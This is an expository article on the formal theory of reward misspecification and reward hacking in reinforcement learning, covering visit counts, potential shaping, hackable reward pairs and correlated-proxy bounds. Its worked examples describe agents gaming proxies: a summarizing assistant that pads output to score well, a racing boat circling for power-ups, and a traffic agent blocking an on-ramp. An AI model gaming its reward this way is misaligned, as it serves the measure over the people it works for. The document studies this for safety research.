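# Formal theories of reward misspecification, proxy optimization and hackability

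## Rewards, policies and visit counts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number set by a rule that someone writes or a model that someone trains, and it rarely matches what that person wants in every situation. This mismatch is called reward misspecification. Its formal theory covers when an agent that earns more of the specified reward does worse by the designer's own standard, how much worse it does, and which precautions provably help.

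The *true reward* is the reward function that describes what the designer wants, and usually nobody can observe it directly. The *proxy reward* is the function the agent optimizes instead. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. This proxy is sensible because, under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Optimizing a proxy can also produce unwanted behavior. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the track.

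In a footnote about money-demand functions in a 1975 conference paper, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart later described the footnote as jocular in *Whither Now?*. People usually paraphrase the remark as a warning that a measure stops being reliable once someone makes it a target, and later writers have distinguished four mechanisms behind it.

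### The decision process

Most of the theorems concern a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Some papers let the reward depend on the next state too. Averaging such a reward over next states gives a reward of the form $R(s,a)$ and leaves every policy's expected total reward unchanged.

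A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. It is deterministic if in every state it puts all the probability on one action.

Discounting means that a reward arriving $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. This keeps infinite sums finite: a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The *return* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

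$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest return.

### Why return is linear in visit counts

The *visit counts* of a policy, which many papers call its occupancy measure, are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$F^\pi(s,a)=p^\pi_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p^\pi_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p^\pi_2(s,a)+\cdots,$$

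where $p^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$.

Write the return as a sum over time steps, then swap the order of the two sums:

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}p^\pi_t(s,a)\,R(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

The left-hand expression sums rewards over time, while the right-hand expression multiplies each state-action pair's reward by the pair's visit count and sums over pairs. The return is therefore the inner product $\langle R,F^\pi\rangle$ of the reward vector and the vector of visit counts. The environment and the policy together determine $F^\pi$, and the reward enters only as weights on these counts.

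A small environment from Skalse and colleagues illustrates this. It has two states, left and right, and two actions, "go left" and "go right", each of which puts the agent in the state it names. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and $\gamma=0.5$. One of the rewards they consider gives 0 for staying left, 3 for moving from left to right, 2 for moving from right to left and 1 for staying right.

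| Policy | Stay left | Left to right | Right to left | Stay right | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Never switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

In the first row, the agent starts on the left in half of all runs and stays there, for a count of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. In the other half it starts on the right, moves left once (a count of 1) and then stays there, for a count of ½ + ¼ + … = 1. The averages are 1.5 for staying left and 0.5 for moving left. Every row sums to 2, since $1/(1-\gamma)=2$. Laidlaw and colleagues multiply the counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution, which does not change any ranking.

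Return is linear in the visit counts but not in the action probabilities. If the agent flips a coin once, at the start, to choose between "always go left" and "always go right", its counts are the average of the rows for those two policies, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), and its return is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. If it instead flips the coin at every step, all four counts become 0.5 and the return is 3, because the agent switches rooms more often and switching earns more reward. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a hallway, where picking a direction and sticking with it produces a very different walk from choosing left or right anew at each step.

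### The polytope of achievable behaviour

Only some lists of nonnegative numbers are the visit counts of a policy. The agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, so for every state $s'$

$$\sum_a F(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,F(s,a).$$

For "always go left" and the left room, this reads 1.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.5). Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a textbook theorem that these equations are also sufficient: every nonnegative solution belongs to some policy. To find that policy, divide each count by the total for its state,

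$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{F(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}F(s,a')},$$

and choose anything at all in states with a total of zero. The same recipe works for problems that stop after a fixed number of steps, as in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026). Applied to the agent that flips its coin once, it yields a policy that stays put with probability ¾ in either room. An agent following that policy behaves quite differently from one that commits at the start, yet the two have the same visit counts and therefore the same return under every possible reward.

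Linear equations and nonnegativity constraints define a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. With $|S||A|$ coordinates and one equation per state, the polytope has dimension $|S|(|A|-1)$. For the two rooms, the dimension is 4 − 2 = 2, and the polytope is a four-sided polygon with one corner for each row of the table.

The corners are deterministic policies in general, and Karwowski and colleagues prove one half of this by repeatedly subtracting the visit counts of deterministic policies. They start with the visit counts $F$ of a policy that randomizes and pick a deterministic policy, with counts $X$, that uses only actions the randomizing policy uses. They then subtract $\alpha X$ from $F$, with $\alpha$ as large as possible without making any entry negative. The remainder, divided by $1-\alpha$, still satisfies the flow equations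 and uses at least one fewer action. Repeating this removes all randomness after finitely many rounds, which shows that $F$ is a weighted average of deterministic policies' counts.

The other half requires showing that no deterministic policy's visit counts are an average of different points. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this by contradiction. If a deterministic policy's counts were an average of two different points $Y$ and $Z$, both would have to be zero wherever the average is zero, because neither can be negative. The policies that produce $Y$ and $Z$ would then take the same single action in every state they reach, so $Y$ and $Z$ would both equal the average, which contradicts their being different.

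A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, which can be found by linear programming. The polytope can still be hard to handle, because it can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, or $2^{100}$ for a hundred states and two actions. Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate paths through it in their experiments.

### When two rewards rank every policy alike

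Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies under consideration in the same order. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant obviously preserves the order. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a less obvious change in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It is *potential shaping*: choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run the additions cancel in a chain,

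$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0),$$

and only the starting state is left. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so every policy's return moves by the same amount.

If $\Phi$ is 0 in the left room and 2 in the right room, the rewards 0, 3, 2, 1 become 0, 4, 0, 0. Only moving from left to right now earns a reward, and a person comparing the two lists would probably think they described different tasks. But the four returns are now 0, 0, 2 and 4, each 1 lower than before, and the return of every other policy also falls by 1. Adding a constant $c$ to all rewards is also potential shaping, with $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere.

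Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than positive scaling and potential shaping may make a suboptimal policy optimal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two rewards order all policies in a known environment the same way if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and a third operation turn one into the other. The third operation moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the average fixed, and is not needed when rewards have the form $R(s,a)$.

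Many different-looking rewards are equivalent, so the plain distance between two reward vectors is a poor guide to how well they agree. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that $R$ and $cR$ rank all policies identically even when a large $c$ puts them far apart, while $\varepsilon R$ and $-\varepsilon R$ can be arbitrarily close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Equivalence also limits what anyone can learn about a reward from data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) states formally that several rewards often fit the same behaviour even when the data are unlimited.

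A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy under consideration the same return. Constant rewards are trivial, and so are rewards built entirely from shaping terms.

### Three actions on a triangle

A one-step problem can illustrate much of the theory. An assistant receives a request to summarize a document and takes one action, which ends the episode. It can refuse (A), write a careful summary (B), or write a padded summary that looks good (C).

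| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 0 | 0 |
| B: careful summary | 1 | 0.9 |
| C: padded summary | 0.2 | 1 |

The proxy correctly gives refusing the lowest reward. Its reward for the careful summary is close to the true reward, but its reward for the padded summary is far from it.

With one state and one step, the visit counts are simply the action probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. They sum to 1, so the policies fill a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". The returns are

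$$J_{\text{true}}=p_B+0.2\,p_C,\qquad J_{\text{proxy}}=0.9\,p_B+p_C.$$

In the triangle with $p_B$ on the horizontal axis and $p_C$ on the vertical axis, "always A" is at the origin. Policies with equal true return lie on parallel contour lines of slope −5, and those with equal proxy return lie on parallel contour lines of slope −0.9. The true contour through "always C" meets the bottom edge at $p_B=0.2$, so an assistant that refuses four requests in five and does the fifth properly has the same true return as one that always pads. The proxy contour through "always B" meets the left edge at $p_C=0.9$, so an assistant that always works carefully has the same proxy return as one that pads nine times in ten and refuses once.

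Moving from the policy that always refuses towards either of the other two raises both returns. Moving from "always B" to "always C" raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.8. The two rewards rank these policies in strictly opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

With a single state, two reward functions are equivalent if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. True rewards of 5, 15 and 7 would therefore be equivalent to 0, 1 and 0.2. Rewards of 0.2, 1 and 0 would not, because they rank refusing above padding, even though the best action is the same.

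Optimization usually begins from some existing behaviour, the *reference policy* $\pi_0$, and two standard quantities measure how far a new policy $\pi$ has moved from it. For the one-step problem they are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}-1.$$

The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are identical and infinite when $\pi$ takes an action that $\pi_0$ never takes. Between these extremes, they can differ greatly. Suppose the reference policy pads one summary in a hundred, and training turns it into a policy that always pads. The KL divergence is ln 100, about 4.6, and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the reference policy had padded only one summary in ten thousand, the KL divergence would double to about 9.2, while the chi-squared divergence would grow about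 a hundredfold to 9,999.

In problems with many states, one must also choose which distributions to compare. Training language models on human feedback usually penalizes the KL divergence between action distributions, while Laidlaw and colleagues argue for the chi-squared divergence between normalized visit counts. The choice matters because a policy that departs from the reference policy in a single state differs in very few of its actions, but may then spend the rest of the run in states that the reference policy almost never enters.

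## Hackable and unhackable pairs of rewards

A designer who cannot write down the true reward might settle for a proxy if training that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., NeurIPS 2022) examines when such a proxy exists. If the agent may end up with any policy, such a proxy almost never exists, because return is linear in visit counts.

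### The definition

Fix an environment and a set $\Pi$ of policies under consideration. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, with returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, form a *hackable pair* if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no two policies in $\Pi$ satisfy both inequalities, the pair is unhackable. A pair can be unhackable even if two policies have equal value under one reward and different values under the other. In the three-action problem, the policies "always write a careful summary" and "always write a padded summary" satisfy both inequalities, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

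The definition requires only that the two policies exist, whether or not any learning algorithm would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues chose this definition because nobody can reliably predict which policy reinforcement learning with neural networks will produce. They cite an agent in a simulated running task that learned to cartwheel instead of run, and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

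Unhackability is symmetric, because swapping the two policies in the definition swaps the roles of the two rewards. This is odd, given that one reward is the goal and the other a stand-in for it. Considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises does not remove the symmetry, because any two policies that satisfy the inequalities already form such a sequence. Unhackability is also not transitive. A constant reward is unhackable with every other reward, since it never ranks one policy above another, so if unhackability were transitive, any two rewards would be unhackable.

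### A cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans and has eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms. The proxies below simplify the true reward by leaving rooms out or by ignoring differences between rooms.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Sets of rooms in opposite order |
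|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | attic (proxy 1, true 1) and bedroom + kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | attic + bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) and kitchen (proxy 1, true 3) |

The proxy can safely omit rooms here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it keeps. In the first row it omits one room worth 1 and keeps two rooms worth 1 each. In the second row it omits two rooms that together are worth more than the attic, which it keeps. Skalse and colleagues found no simpler general rule than checking that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

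The safe rows are safe only because the robot never randomizes. In the first row, if one robot cleans just the kitchen and another cleans just the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise cleans nothing, their true returns are 1 and 0.5, but their proxy returns are 0 and 0.5. The two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders, so the pair becomes hackable.

### Why the set of all policies leaves no room

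Randomization has this effect in every environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions and no unreachable states. Call a set of policies *open* if any sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that, in these environments, if $\Pi$ contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on $\Pi$ are equivalent on $\Pi$. The set of all policies contains an open set, so the theorem applies to it.

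Under the exact statement, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. The paper's abstract has a looser version, in which "two reward functions can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". Read literally, this is false, because a non-constant reward and its double rank all policies identically. A trivial proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from, and an equivalent proxy already ranks all policies as the true reward does.

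The proof is short if policies may have memory, so that a policy can flip a coin before the first step and act on the result for the rest of the run. Suppose that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are unhackable and that neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, namely a policy with the highest $R_2$ return among those with the highest $R_1$ return. If another policy had a higher $R_2$ return, its $R_1$ return would have to be at least as high, because the pair is unhackable. It would then also have the highest $R_1$ return, which contradicts the choice of the first policy. The same argument gives a policy that is worst under both.

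Now let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best policy for the whole run with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both returns increase linearly from their minimum to their maximum. Every policy $\pi$ therefore matches exactly one mixture's $R_1$ return, at $\lambda=\alpha$, and exactly one mixture's $R_2$ return, at $\lambda=\beta$. If $\alpha<\beta$, the mixture with $\lambda=(\alpha+\beta)/2$ has a higher $R_1$ return than $\pi$ but a lower $R_2$ return, so the pair is hackable. If $\alpha>\beta$, the inequalities flip and the pair is still hackable. So an unhackable pair has $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies by this number.

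In the three-action problem, suppose a better proxy gives 0 for refusing, 1 for a careful summary and 0.5 for a padded one. It ranks the actions correctly but overrates padding, whose true reward is 0.2. An assistant that writes a careful summary 35% of the time and otherwise refuses has an expected return of 0.35 under both rewards. That is better than always padding under the true reward (0.2) but worse under the proxy (0.5). To be unhackable, a proxy has to get the relative sizes of the rewards right as well as their order.

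Skalse and colleagues point out that the coin-flipping policy is usually not memoryless, meaning that its action depends on more than the current state. This doesn't matter for the set of *all* memoryless policies, because some memoryless policy always has the same visit counts as the mixture. A smaller set might not contain the mixtures, so the proof for smaller sets uses contour lines.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the visit counts of an open set of policies form a region with the same dimension as the polytope of all visit counts. The points with the same $R_1$ return as a given point inside this region lie on a flat contour through it, and so do the points with the same $R_2$ return. If the two contours cross at an angle, they cut the region into four wedges. In two of the wedges, one return is higher than at the given point and the other is lower, so the pair is hackable. The contours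 of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide, and since return is linear, they must be parallel everywhere else too. The two returns then rise either in opposite directions, which makes the pair hackable, or in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent.

With the original proxy, the contours cross in the triangle of the three-action problem, so there are such wedges around every interior point. Suppose an assistant initially writes a careful summary with probability 0.4, pads with probability 0.3 and refuses with probability 0.3. Changing these probabilities to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 raises the proxy return from 0.66 to 0.77 and lowers the true return from 0.46 to 0.40.

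### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues considered two ways of discarding policies that a competent learning algorithm would be unlikely to produce, but neither helps. The first keeps only policies whose return is within some $\varepsilon>0$ of the best, and the second keeps only policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least $\delta$, for some $\delta<1$. Both sets still contain open sets. Return varies continuously with the action probabilities, so a slightly randomized version of an optimal policy can shift a little in any direction and remain near-optimal. A slightly randomized version of a deterministic policy can likewise shift a little in any direction and remain nearly deterministic.

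Suppose the designer keeps only assistants whose proxy return is at least 0.95, where the best possible is 1. "Always pad" qualifies, and so does an assistant that writes careful and padded summaries equally often. Moving from the even mixture to "always pad" raises the proxy return from 0.95 to 1 and cuts the true return from 0.6 to 0.2. The same happens among policies that give some action a probability of at least 0.9. Moving from a policy that pads nine times in ten and writes carefully otherwise to "always pad" raises the proxy return from 0.99 to 1 and cuts the true return from 0.28 to 0.2.

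Keeping only policies that are near-optimal under the *true* reward does not remove the hackable pairs either, but it does limit the damage. If every remaining policy is within 0.1 of the best true return, no switch between them can lower the true return by more than 0.1. A designer who cannot observe the true reward cannot impose this restriction, but can keep policies close to a reference policy, as measured by KL divergence. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, however, the policies near it also contain an open set. Theorem 1 is about whether a bad pair exists, so it applies to a tiny neighbourhood as much as to the whole polytope.

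### Finite sets of policies

Theorem 1 does not apply when only finitely many policies are considered, such as the deterministic ones. In that case, by Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, every reward $R_1$ has a non-trivial $R_2$ that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. The proof changes $R_1$ gradually until it becomes $-R_1$, which reverses every strict ranking. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before they can swap places. The reward at the first tie gives equal returns to at least two policies that $R_1$ ranks strictly, and it reverses none of $R_1$'s strict rankings.

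In the three-action problem, lowering the true reward for padding from 0.2 to 0 ties padding with refusing. The resulting reward is 0 for refusing, 1 for a careful summary and 0 for a padded one. It is unhackable with respect to the true reward as long as the assistant always takes the same action. The construction has limited practical use because it starts from the true reward, which the designer does not have.

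Skalse and colleagues call $R_2$ a *simplification* of $R_1$ if it reverses none of $R_1$'s rankings, keeps all of its ties and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. In the cleaning robot example, a proxy that rewards every room equally simplifies a true reward of 1, 1.5 and 2 for the three rooms, because the true reward gives all eight sets of rooms different returns and the proxy only turns some of these differences into ties. If the true reward is 1 for every room, a proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable but is not a simplification, because the true reward ties cleaning only the attic with cleaning only the kitchen and the proxy ranks the attic higher.

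Whether a simplification exists depends on how many ties the original reward already has, because a simplification must preserve all of them, which limits how the reward can change. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues tests for this by counting dimensions. Roughly, the reward must be able to vary in at least two independent directions while preserving the ties, because with only one it can only be rescaled or change sign.

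For example, in the environment with two rooms and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues checked all 4! = 24 strict orderings of the policies by computer and found that only 12 come from any reward. The polytope is a flat four-sided figure, so a reward's ranking of the policies depends only on the direction in the plane in which return rises fastest. For each of the six pairs of policies, the directions that tie the pair form a line. These six lines pass through one point and cut the plane into 12 sectors, and the ordering stays the same within each.

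The missing orderings violate an equation that holds for every reward:

$$J(\text{always left})+J(\text{always right})=1.5\,J(\text{never switch})+0.5\,J(\text{always switch}).$$

No reward can therefore place "always go left" and "always go right" both above the other two policies.

Each sector has two edges, and each edge ties one pair of policies. The reward of 0, 3, 2 and 1 from the earlier table lies on an edge that ties "always go left" with "never switch", and it ranks "always go right" above them and "always switch" highest. It therefore simplifies the ordering that ranks the policies, from lowest to highest, as "always go left", "never switch", "always go right" and "always switch". "Never switch" and "always go right" are neighbours in that ordering, but no non-trivial simplification of it ties them. A reward that ties any three of the policies ties all four, because no three corners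 of the figure lie on one line.

Theorem 2 needed a correction. As first published, it required only that two policies in the set have different visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this is not enough. Suppose all the visit counts lie on a single line, and let $c_\pi$ be the position of policy $\pi$ on it. Then

$$J_R(\pi)=J_R(\pi_0)+c_\pi k_R,$$

where $\pi_0$ is a fixed policy on the line and $k_R$ is a single number that depends on the reward. If $k_R$ is positive, the policies rank in one order along the line. If it is negative they rank in the reverse order, and if it is zero they all tie. Two non-trivial rewards are then either equivalent or hackable, with nothing in between.

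The original statement fails for any set of exactly two policies, because their visit counts always lie on one line. The original proof relied on the trivial rewards being too small a set to block every path from $R_1$ to $-R_1$. When the visit counts lie on one line, the trivial rewards separate $R_1$ from $-R_1$, so every path passes through them. The corrected theorem adds the condition that the counts do not all lie on one line. A corollary in the 2022 paper states that a non-trivial simplification exists for any finite set of two or more policies without ties, and it fails for two policies for the same reason. The 2026 paper treats the error as minor, which seems right, because three policies in general position are enough to avoid it.

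### Imperfect world models

The 2026 paper is mainly about agents that plan inside a *world model*, a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. In this setting, the reward is correct but the transition probabilities are wrong. By analogy with hackable rewards, two transition models are *exploitable* if some policy has a higher return than another under the first model and a lower return under the second.

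*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Theorem 1 to this case by proving that any two non-trivial transition models that are not equivalent are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. The contour argument does not carry over, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, and because the same policy has different visit counts under different models. The new proof works directly with action probabilities. A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it has a gradient at every policy that gives all actions some probability. If the gradients of the two returns do not point the same way at some policy in the open set, then some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they point the same way throughout the open set, they must do so everywhere, because the returns are ratios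 of polynomials, and the two models then rank all policies alike. Theorem 1 for rewards follows as a special case.

Theorem 2 has no such counterpart. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, another never earns any reward, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The third policy ranks between the other two whatever the transition probabilities are, so all transition models are equivalent on this set and no unexploitable, non-equivalent pair exists. This failure is fairly benign, since no world model could give the wrong ranking of these three policies. The paper leaves open which finite policy sets do allow such a pair.

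It does offer a graded version. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders and each does so by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action, which is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step. Then the models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable on any set of policies as long as

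$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is 11, and with $\delta=0.0001$ it is 101. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

### Whether the definition is too strict

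By Theorem 1, every non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward is hackable, so hackability does not distinguish good proxies from terrible ones. Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement that a proxy be unhackable "clearly too restrictive" and define reward hacking relative to a reference policy instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a narrower test, under which a proxy is misspecified if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the truly optimal policy. The proxy that gives 0 for refusing, 1 for a careful summary and 0.5 for a padded one is hackable but not misspecified in this sense, because a careful summary is still the best action under it.

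Hackability also does not show whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They propose comparing the policy with baselines that include not deploying the agent. If refusing every request stands for having no assistant, the assistant that always pads is an improvement, with a true return of 0.2 against 0, even though it is a textbook case of hacking.

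Skalse and colleagues concede most of this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and trace the main problem to its symmetry. A complicated behaviour with a high true return and a low proxy return, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, makes a pair hackable even though an agent is unlikely to come across it while optimizing the proxy. They worry more about simple behaviours of this kind, because an agent might find one early in training, when both returns are still rising, and then abandon it as the proxy return climbs further. They suggest counting a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some threshold, or weighting reversals by how likely the agent is to encounter them in training.

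They also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings. Theorem 1 concerns which policies exist, so predicting which of the nine settings would lead to hacking also requires knowing where training starts, how far it goes and what it finds along the way.

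The paper's practical conclusions go further than this reply allows. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable with respect to a reward that encodes broad human values, and that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The claims about hackability follow from the theorem, at least when the agent may randomize, but the claim about safety does not, because a hackable proxy can still be safe to optimize if training stops early enough or never reaches the bad policies. Their recommendation, which does not depend on the safety claim, is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and to validate the policy itself before deploying it. They also list alternatives to maximizing a reward, including imitation learning and quantilizers, which sample from the better part of a reference distribution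 instead of taking the best option.

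## Reward hacking defined against a reference policy

A proxy usually works in the situations its designer had in mind, as average speed does in the traffic simulator under ordinary driving. Likewise, a reward model trained on an existing language model's outputs is most reliable on similar outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. In the short talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that this policy represents the behaviour the designer pictured when writing the reward or, if the reward was learned, the behaviour that supplied the data.

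### A reasonable proxy and a threshold for failure

A definition of reward hacking must separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never sensible stand-ins for the goal. Training an agent on the negative of the true reward would lower the true return, but this would hardly count as reward hacking. The definition must also specify how low the true return has to be for a policy to count as a failure, because optimizing an imperfect proxy rarely gives the best possible policy, and a mediocre result is not hacking.

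Let $d^\pi=(1-\gamma)F^\pi$ be the visit counts of a policy, scaled to sum to 1, and let $J(\pi)$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ be the average true reward $R$ and the average proxy reward $\tilde R$ under $d^\pi$. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy's visit counts $d^{\pi_0}$. Then $\tilde R$ is an *r-correlated proxy* if

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_0}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\right]>0.$$

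Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. A proxy is *hackable* if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The negative of the true reward is not a proxy, because its correlation with the true reward is −1 under every reference policy.

The two rewards may disagree without limit about things the reference policy never does. In the traffic simulator, for example, the agent learns to park a car on the highway on-ramp. The cars on the highway then never have to let anyone merge, so average speed stays high, while the commutes of the cars stuck on the ramp grow without end. Some work on robust MDPs allows the two rewards to differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere, and a definition with that limit would exclude this case.

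Suppose that in the three-action problem the reference policy refuses, writes a careful summary and pads with probability ⅓ each. Its true return is 0.4 and its proxy return is 0.63. Under this policy, the true and proxy rewards have standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.45 and a correlation of 0.58, so the proxy meets the correlation requirement. The policy that maximizes the proxy return always pads. Its true return is 0.2, half that of the reference policy, so the proxy is hackable.

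### A lower bound on the true return

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues applies to every policy $\pi$ that does nothing the reference policy never does:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_0})}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the change in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy. The square-root term penalizes moving away from the reference policy, and it shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

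The proof shifts and scales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can move when the visit counts change. Rearranging gives the theorem.

As the correlation $r$ falls, the bracket shrinks faster than $1/r$ grows. The right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, a factor that equals 0.32 for a correlation of 0.58 and 0.05 for a correlation of 0.1.

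In the three-action problem, the bound works out as follows.

| Policy | Chi-squared | Proxy return | Lowest true return the bound allows | Actual true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (⅓ each) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always pad | 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Always careful | 2 | 0.90 | −0.01 | 1 |
| Half careful, half padded | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The bound guarantees an improvement over the reference policy only for the mixture. It correctly does not guarantee one for always padding, but it gives even less assurance about the best policy.

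The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy return minus a penalty,

$$\tilde J(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_0})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

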